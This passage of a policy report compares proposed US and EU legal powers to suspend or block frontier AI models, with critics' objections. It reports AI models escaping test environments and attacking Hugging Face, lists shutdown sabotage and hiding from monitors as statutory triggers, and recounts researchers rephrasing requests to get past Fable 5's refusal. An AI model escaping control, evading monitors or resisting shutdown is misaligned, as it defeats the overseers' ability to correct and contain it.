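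Critics also expect licensing to protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams. The Romney bill says new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but its definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A university group that adapted a large open-weight model and wanted to share the result would have to run the official evaluation and notify the government.

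According to Belfield, start-ups and academic groups will not be able to afford frontier runs anyway. Whether that is true depends on where the threshold is set. The chip described earlier in the report would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $56 million if the chip ran at full speed, and perhaps twice that in practice. An approval process costing $5 million would add up to a tenth to that cost. At 10^25 operations, the run would cost about $6 million, so the same process could nearly double the bill. It would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $5 billion run.

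A regulator could reduce this advantage by paying for the tests itself, as the Hawley–Blumenthal programme might, or by charging fees in proportion to the size of the run. It could also raise the threshold as computing became cheaper. But by then a small model trained with better methods may be as dangerous as an older large one, and raising the threshold would risk exempting such a model from approval.

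## The case for a reserve power written into statute

Licensing every frontier model would delay many harmless releases to catch a few dangerous ones. Supporters of a reserve power want releases to go ahead without permission, with the government having a lawful way to stop the dangerous ones. The most detailed American draft is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

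### Why supporters want a statute

Much of their case rests on what happened to Fable 5. When the Commerce Department withdrew its export controls at the end of June, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Developers had no published test for when it might do so. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this uncertainty with a clear, temporary power, and the Atlantic Council wants published criteria and orders that expire. Such a law would let developers find out beforehand what might get their models banned.

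A statute could also let the government stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans, which export-control law does not. A reserve power can therefore appeal to companies that fear improvised bans as well as to people who fear AI. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

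*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes audits, incident reports and a single national standard but does not mention the bill's emergency orders. Its argument for a light touch also applies to those orders. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill covers "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and spares everyone else. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to that week's news that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

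Some outside supporters singled out the emergency power. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Alliance for a Better Future praises the bill's "meaningful emergency response authority". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, makes a related point about outside evaluation, which he thinks would quickly give the government something better than "exec branch scrambles".

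### The finding behind an order

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

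The incident must also be of a listed kind. One is a model giving someone help they could not get publicly with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The others are a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

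The secretary must set out the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must first apply them to the case and attach the results. Section 8 does not require the department to publish any methods, which weakens this duty. The secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement.

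The Atlantic Council's plan is stricter, because Commerce could enforce a restriction only after a written finding from CAISI. Section 8 gives CAISI no role. A June draft of the bill would have had CAISI run a system of outside auditors, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. The July bill gives that job to the new under secretary.

The secretary would learn of dangers largely through auditors. The biggest developers would each have to retain a licensed private auditor and let it see internal records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An auditor that judged a model to be an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Ministers who screen takeovers have no equivalent source inside the companies. An auditor that depends on a developer's business might hesitate to make such a referral,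 so the bill requires Commerce to write conflict-of-interest rules. Commerce would also have to revoke the licence of an auditor that had verified inadequately protected models, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it.

The June directive against Fable 5 would have been hard to justify under this test. By Anthropic's account, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, far short of a billion dollars of damage. Officials may have had other evidence, but they would have had to write it down. Anthropic's second argument, that competing models could do the same work, might have helped it less, because the bill disregards publicly available information only if the public can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

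### Provisional and final orders

An order would normally come in two stages. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and without any technical assessment. Before issuing it, the secretary would give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the secretary decided the danger was too imminent to wait, the secretary could issue the order first, with a written explanation, and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

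A provisional order would take effect as soon as Commerce served it. The table shows the longest timetable for a developer that waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for Commerce's ruling |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
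| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses |

At the hearing, Commerce would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the developer would in effect be asking the department to correct itself. Court review would come later and raise separate problems.

The secretary could issue a final order only after ruling on the hearing request or, if the developer made no request, after the ten days had passed. A provisional order would lapse on day 45, or seven days after the ruling if that came sooner. A developer that requested a hearing on day 1 and got its ruling on day 31 would be free of the provisional order on day 38 unless Commerce had issued a final order by then. In the timetable above, Commerce would have only five days between the ruling and the lapse.

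Commerce can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and it cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity without materially different facts. If it were still writing its ruling on day 46, the restriction would end. This gives officials a strong reason to meet the deadlines, but a staffing problem could also lift the restriction on a dangerous model.

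A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Even without a renewal, an order that ran its full 135 days could last for most of a model's time at the frontier, since Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months.

An order could also end early. Each order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the restriction, in whole or in part, once the developer meets those criteria or the risk has passed. A developer can apply for this at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days but can quickly dismiss repeat applications that contain nothing new. These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to negotiate its return to the market.

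### What an order would cover

The secretary could restrict a model without shutting it down completely. An order could apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while certain safeguards were missing. For example, Commerce could let a developer keep serving existing customers but bar it from releasing the weights, or forbid automated hacking tasks until the developer had installed a better filter.

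An order would be this precise only if the secretary chose to make it so. Section 8 allows restrictions on categories of people, so Commerce could still bar foreign nationals, and a company that could not check nationality would again have to cut off everyone. The order must include a timetable for compliance, but the bill sets no minimum period, so Commerce could again give a company ninety minutes.

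Unless it provides otherwise, an order would also cover versions made by changing the model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, compressing the model or merging it with another. Without this rule, a developer could make a small change, rename the model and release it the next day. The order would also cover any model developed after the order is served and trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. There is good reason for this, because training a new model on an older one's answers can pass on many of the older model's abilities. But it could be very expensive for a developer that had already used the restricted model to produce much of its next model's training data.

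The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model and was acting independently. The rules on modified models would therefore do little to contain weights that were already public.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent, because the largest developers could afford $10 million a day for a while, but few executives would risk ten years in prison to launch a product.

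Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and describe any redactions. It would not have to publish provisional orders, so customers could lose a model for up to 45 days without seeing the official reason. Four congressional committees would receive every order and its stated basis within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. This would give outsiders some protection against favouritism if at least one committee was willing to ask Commerce difficult questions.

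### One lawful route, for one kind of reason

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another statute for such a restriction unless it expressly referred to Section 8. A restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Supporters who dislike the events of June have the most to gain from this clause, because without it Commerce could ignore the new procedure and send another export-control letter.

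However, whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he cited the risk of diversion to the wrong recipients. If a future secretary gave that as the reason for imposing controls, Commerce could argue that section 8 did not apply. To guard against this, the bill covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore try to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, though that would be difficult if the real discussions were classified.

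Informal pressure would be even harder to control. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and a statute making such requests unenforceable would change little, because officials never tried to enforce this one. The statute might still help a company that wanted to refuse, because its lawyers would know that officials could not carry out a threat without making a written finding.

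### Competing American designs

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also from the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. Large commercial providers would have to maintain the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would also consider requiring less drastic options, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

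*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. A model's unintended conduct qualifies if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. So does sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Some of these could happen without hurting anyone, which makes the power more useful for early intervention than the word "incident" suggests.

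The bill might not cover the event that prompted it. A covered incident must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but Congress would do better to settle the point in the bill's text.

The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Delay by the secretary would therefore keep the model offline, whereas under the FRONTIER Act official delay would lift the restriction. The Kill Switch Act also gives orders no expiry date. It does more than the FRONTIER Act to make a shutdown technically possible, but provides much weaker means of ending one.

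Senate negotiators were working on a third design in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. By mid-September they had published no text and were still discussing how strong the power should be and who should run the safety tests.

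Unlike an emergency order, a duty of care would apply at all times, even when no official had noticed a problem. It would push developers to prevent risks that were serious but not yet imminent. But developers would not know exactly what the duty required until regulators or courts had applied it to real cases.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Commerce would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, but it could not halt a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and other agencies could not suspend the model at all, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company spokesperson said the proposal gives the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill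 to lawmakers*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in putting a judge between itself and the department that took Fable 5 offline. The proposal still deserves attention, because a judge, rather than the department, would decide the hardest question, whether the evidence is good enough, before the model is taken offline.

| Design | Who decides | What they must establish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
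| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Operation of, or access to, a commercial system |
| Senate draft, September | The government, in a form still under discussion | The model is unsafe | Release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release or use |

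### Where the bills stood in December

None of these designs had become law by the start of December 2026. Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models during tests to the FRONTIER Act, and wanted a House committee to vote on amendments in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Obernolte instead hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November 18, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

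By then, Trahan was reworking the bill. Her revision would widen the duty to report incidents and require developers to undergo audits and make disclosures about recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI with little human help. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that it would also leave more protective state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead without him.

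The revision also provides for an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. These orders could be an important addition if the office could issue them before a risk became catastrophic and imminent. Under the July text, federal and state attorneys general can sue a developer for breaking the reporting and audit rules, and Commerce can suspend its model in an emergency, but there are few options between a lawsuit and a suspension. An order to repair one safeguard within two weeks would often be more proportionate than either.

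Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal of the same name, which would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The House outline is not yet a bill, so its triggers and deadlines cannot yet be compared with those in section 8.

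Pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. A new reserve power will probably need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

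### The European power already in force

The European Union has gone further than any of these drafts by putting its reserve power into law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The articles give the Commission a sequence of steps.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself through an interface, the source code or other technical means. The office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Article 93 lets the Commission request changes to bring the provider into compliance, measures to reduce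 a risk, or limits on the model's availability, up to withdrawal or recall.

Providers must comply with this request, because they can otherwise be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty for a single violation.

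Under the European test, the Commission can require measures to reduce a risk without an emergency, once an evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can therefore act on a danger that may take a year to cause harm. The process is also gentler, since the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue and accept binding commitments instead of imposing a measure. But Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction, so an American developer would be better protected in this respect under section 8.

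The European power also has no automatic standstill, so a provider can release a model in Europe while the AI Office is still reading its documents. Because the rules apply mainly to models on the European market, they will usually not reach a model that an American company uses only internally. The powers have been enforceable for only four months, which is too short to show whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model or settle for commitments.

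### Whether "imminent" comes too late

People who favour prior approval will probably object that a government waiting for an imminent catastrophe will usually act too late. How strong this objection is depends partly on what "imminent" means. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable, material chance of disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. On that reading, a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent would pose an imminent catastrophic risk on the day its developer finished it.

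A secretary's lawyers might hesitate to rely on this reading because the section's title refers to emergencies and a judge may expect "imminent" to mean that harm is near. If Congress wants the literal meaning, it should remove the word or state that the harm itself need not be near.

Even the literal reading leaves a timing problem. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when they deploy it, so Commerce might receive the report on launch day. An auditor could raise concerns sooner, but the bill requires only the very largest developers to have one, and the 72-hour deadline for a referral starts only when the auditor has reached a conclusion. An auditor that needed three more weeks of tests could not make the developer wait for the results.

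How much this matters depends on whether the developer still controls the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, Commerce can issue a provisional order within hours and the developer can switch the model off. Some users may have done harm by then, but their access ends. With open weights, an order issued the day after release is nearly useless. Internal use falls between the two, because a company can stop using its own model as long as it still controls it.

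The power would be even harder to use on training runs. Section 8 covers development, so the secretary could in principle halt a run. But the secretary would need evidence that an unfinished model presents a catastrophic risk, and nobody can yet test what it will be able to do. Commerce would probably use this part of the power after something had gone wrong during a run, such as the model escaping its test environment.

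Supporters of the high threshold can reply that it protects developers from a department that has already banned a model on disputed evidence. They can add that the secretary needs only a preliminary determination to begin, a low bar for an order that takes effect immediately. Both replies are reasonable for models that a developer can switch off, but much weaker for open weights, because the government's only chance to act comes before anyone has been hurt.

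### What an ordinary call-in would add

An ordinary call-in would separate the decision to examine a model from the decision to stop it. To examine a model, the authority would only need to show that the case was significant enough. English ministers can call in a planning application without finding that the building would cause harm, and the British test for calling in a takeover is lower than the test for a final order.

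For AI, the first test might be met if a model is much better at hacking than anything already available, or if its developer is about to publish the weights of an unusually capable system. The release would wait for a fixed period while evaluators examined the model. To refuse the release, the authority would then have to make a written finding of serious danger, much like the one in section 8 but without the word "imminent". If it made no such finding by its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

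A lower test makes sense for a short delay because the delay costs far less than the disaster it might prevent. Whether it is worthwhile in a particular case depends on a simple comparison:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of delay ÷ (chance that the review finds the danger × damage avoided)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay costs the developer and its customers $300 million, that a review would catch a dangerous model half the time, and that stopping one would avoid $100 billion in damage. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous were above 0.6%. A chance that small may justify a 30-day review, though it would not support an official finding that the model was dangerous and would be a poor basis for a permanent ban. The threshold is sensitive to these figures, and would rise to 6% if the review would catch only one dangerous model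 in twenty.

The two powers could work together. A call-in would deal with significant models before release, and an emergency order would deal with dangers that emerged later or that the review had missed. The FRONTIER Act contains most of what is needed for emergency orders. To add a call-in power, Congress would have to require notice well before a release, create a standstill and set a separate test of significance.

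The lower test would also make the power easier to misuse. An official who disliked a company could call in each of its models and delay every release by a month, even after finding nothing wrong. For a model that spends about five months at the frontier, 30 days is a fifth of its most valuable period. A call-in statute would therefore need to make the authority publish its reasons for each call-in and set a firm limit on extensions, even if the authority never refused a release.

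## The case against a government veto over AI models

Some people oppose any veto because of that risk of misuse, however carefully Congress drafts it. They include analysts at two think tanks, the libertarian Cato Institute and the free-market James Madison Institute in Florida. Most of them accept that frontier models can be dangerous, but they don't want officials to have the final say over a release.

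Much of the critics' case dates from early May 2026, a month before Trump's order. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, recalls that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had said the administration might require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The critics were therefore arguing against prior approval, but most of their arguments also apply to a call-in power, because it also lets officials refuse a release.

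### Political favour and punishment

A developer earns nothing from a new model before releasing it, so an official who can delay the release can ask for something in return. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, expects the requests to grow. One administration might ask for proof that a model will not help anyone build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, where he says regulators turned a light registration scheme into a licensing system by withholding approval. But such powers do not always grow. British ministers have called in only about half as many takeovers as their government expected.

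Castro applies the argument to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February the government could stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's models, but the company could keep selling to everyone else. With a veto over releases, officials could have blocked all of Anthropic's new models until the company accepted the Pentagon's terms.

A remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is vice chair of the White House's super intelligence task force, has since given the critics a US example. According to the Cato Institute, he said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A company could fail to cooperate in ways unrelated to safety.

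But Michael could make this threat without any AI statute. Officials had reportedly blocked some expansions of access to Project Glasswing even before the June order, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that a country without actual regulation gets this kind of improvised control instead. If so, companies would still face informal government control even if legislators refused to create a formal veto.

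Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, largely accepts this, although he writes for Cato. He considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but says an agency acting under a statute would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He asks Congress for a regime limited to significant risks.

An opponent of every veto could answer that Congress should outlaw the informal one by passing the FRONTIER Act's ban on using other statutes without the emergency power that goes with it. This position is consistent, but it would leave officials no lawful way to stop a dangerous model, and a president who faced one would probably look for another way to act. The ban also would not prevent private requests like the one OpenAI accepted over GPT-5.6.

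### Lawyers, contacts and new companies

Review also costs money, and a large company can afford it more easily than a new one. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) says economists were less surprised than most people when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's joke that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition".

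Contacts could matter even more than money under a call-in power, since a company on good terms with officials might never have a model called in. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Abundance Institute, sees a similar weakness in the June order. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post, he points out that the order sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered or to advise on which partners may receive it. He thinks officials could use those gaps "to pick winners and losers". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, makes the same criticism of the trusted-partner system but considers the drawbacks acceptable given how serious the cyber threats are.

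Supporters of a statute reply that it can spare small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need to hire a licensed auditor. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse concedes that this leaves out "a garage lab", but worries that a shortage of auditors would slow everyone who needed one. A challenger would face this delay just as it became big enough to compete with the leaders.

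The events of 2026 only partly fit the incumbency argument. The Commerce Department's directive and the White House's request applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, so size did not protect them. But Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations with senior officials, and a start-up might not have had that access.

### The security specialists' letter

On June 14, two days after the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, security specialists published an open letter called "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable*. An early report counted 42 signatures. By June 16 there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's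 Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The signatories did not deny that Mythos-class models can find flaws in software and write working attacks. They argued that other models could do this too, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, so the ban deprived defenders of a tool while attackers could still use others like it. They also thought the Chinese government probably had stronger systems than the public knew about, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. In their letter, they joked that Fable's safeguards were so strict that security specialists had laughed at them on launch day.

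Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and signed the letter, had read the research behind the directive. She says the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. When they asked for a security review, Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. She thinks a developer could not block such requests without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had shown her the paper and asked for her assessment, so she was not neutral, but her account is specific enough that the researchers could correct any errors.

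The letter's argument is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Stamos himself said that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn such test scripts into fully autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Commerce had restricted Mythos 5 in the same directive.

The signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but agreed on a process that included democratic rule-making and scientific evaluation. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) adds that they wanted companies to have time to fix problems and the government to intervene only as far as public safety required. A well-designed veto could meet all these demands, so the letter is better evidence against the June directive than against vetoes in general.

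A government can also restrict a model while keeping it available to defenders. In a May letter, members of Congress asked Cairncross to expand "controlled defensive access" for trusted defenders (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Commerce similarly returned Mythos 5 to vetted users. But small businesses and local governments are unlikely to be on any list of trusted defenders, and many of them have the weakest security.

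OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a limited window for strengthening defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. Delaying a model's release for government review gives defenders a head start on attackers if they can use the model during the review, but uses up part of that window if they have to wait for the release.

Developers may also respond to the threat of a ban by removing abilities that defenders need. Londoño reports that Fable 5 came back with new safeguards that limited what it could do and sent more requests to weaker models. Users therefore still lacked some of the model's abilities after the ban ended.

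### Why officials might be too cautious

Economists have long argued that drug regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. The public knows whom to blame when a regulator approves a medicine that kills people, but the families of people who die waiting for a delayed medicine rarely learn that it would have saved them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) compares AI approval with the FDA, which it says has held back promising medicines.

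With the invented figures used earlier, a month's review was worthwhile if the chance that a model was dangerous was above 0.6%. But an official might count only a tenth of the losses from delay, because most of the people who lose out never complain. That official would use a threshold of 0.06%, and many more harmless models would have to wait.

An official who cannot judge the evidence has even more reason to be cautious. Kevin Frazier, whom Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) places at Cato, notes that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

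However, the public can also blame officials for blocking AI. Trump postponed his order after complaints from technology leaders, and Clayton has publicly worried about losing to other countries. The Fable 5 ban drew protests within two days, partly because customers had already used the model. A veto before release would draw fewer complaints, since people do not miss a model they have never tried. The argument that officials will be too cautious is therefore stronger against a call-in than against an emergency shutdown.

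A statute can offset some of this bias. If it lets the developer go ahead once the deadline passes, an official cannot block a model by doing nothing and must give a written reason to stop it. Opponents of a veto also have to account for the developer's bias in the opposite direction.

The harm from the 2026 interventions is easiest to measure in lost time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were shut down for nineteen days and that the launch of GPT-5.6 was restricted for two weeks. For a model that is replaced after five months, nineteen days is about an eighth of its most valuable period. Converting these delays into lost revenue would require estimating how many customers bought later and how many went elsewhere.

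They are also only a rough guide to the harm a statutory review would cause. Commerce shut down Fable 5 when people were already using it, whereas a review that started during the developer's own tests might delay the launch by only a few days. Castro's comparison with new aircraft, whose safety reviews he says take five to nine years, is even less useful, because most of the American bills set deadlines of weeks or months.

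### Foreign customers

The June directive named foreign nationals, who had no vote in the country that issued it. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel argues that the directive showed allied users that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. She expects foreign governments to respond by building their own models or relying on open ones.

Both were already happening. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national AI programme was building on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hurel's examples show that foreign customers have alternatives, but not how much business American developers lost because of the directive, since there were other reasons for both projects.

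Secret reviews could also damage trust. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Dean Ball at the Foundation for American Innovation, supported the June order but warned that passing models through a spy agency before release could reduce demand for them in Europe. He wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to run the tests instead.

A call-in before release would avoid the worst of this, because no customer would yet depend on the model, though foreign users might get it later. An emergency power would still expose them to sudden loss of service, but a statute could let existing customers continue for a short period where the danger allowed. Hurel wants governments to publish what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner, but she does not ask them to give up access to models. She points to the EU's AI Office as a body whose powers have a published legal basis.

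Even without an AI veto, foreign customers would still be at risk under current export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against them in June.

### What opponents would have instead

Castro and Loesel both favour voluntary testing by CAISI. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) sets out the most detailed version. Developers would give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before its general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing federal fund to help governments and companies find and repair weaknesses.

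This plan would use the time before release to protect possible victims, which a veto alone does not do. But a developer could decline to take part, or launch on schedule regardless of what CAISI found. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting partly because CAISI is too small to assess models systematically.

Congress could make the tests compulsory without adding a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one such framework, in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Even then, the findings would restrain a developer only through publicity, the threat of lawsuits or its own conscience.

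Another option is to make companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and how they will respond to any they find. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A framework lets outsiders see what a company has promised before a release, but the company writes the promises and can make them weak. After the summer's escapes from test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI (2026) said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

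Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps its promises. According to SmarterX, Ball wants government-certified auditors to do this for each developer, so that the government regulates companies instead of individual models. Auditors working inside a company could see a model long before its launch and could also examine how the company uses it internally. They could not stop a release, but a bad report might persuade the company's directors or insurers to do so. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. This suggests that audits work better with some official power behind them than as a complete substitute for it.

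The Cato Institute also warns, in a comment on free speech, that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice once government buyers, courts and business partners expect companies to meet them.

Lyons would rely more on liability. Lawsuits would make companies pay for harm and show, case by case, which design choices cause it. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to test more carefully before a release, but only up to the amount it could afford to lose, and only if it believes it would lose in court. Just Security criticizes the industry for opposing new AI laws on the grounds that existing law is enough, then arguing in court that existing law does not cover AI. Congress could resolve this by stating when developers are liable, which would strengthen the deterrent without giving any official a veto.

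The last option is to punish harmful uses instead of restricting models. Castro compares AI to publishing, where the law punishes fraud and defamation afterwards instead of requiring permission to print. The June order already tells the attorney general to pursue crimes committed with AI. Prosecution can deter fraudsters in the United States, but it does much less to deter hackers who work for a foreign government. For that reason, Castro also wants companies and governments to repair the insecure software that attackers exploit. These repairs could start before any particular release and would also protect against foreign models that no American official could veto. But they would take years, and they would not stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon.

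## Which AI activities count as nationally significant, and at what stage

Anyone who wants a government to test, delay or block AI models has to say which ones. Ministers who call in English planning applications can ask whether a scheme matters beyond one council's area, but almost any AI model on the internet would meet that test because it has users across the country. The test for AI has to identify the models that could do exceptional harm, and do so early. Officials can find out before training starts how much computing power it will use, but they may not learn how dangerous the model is until people have used it.

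### Where laws and bills draw the line

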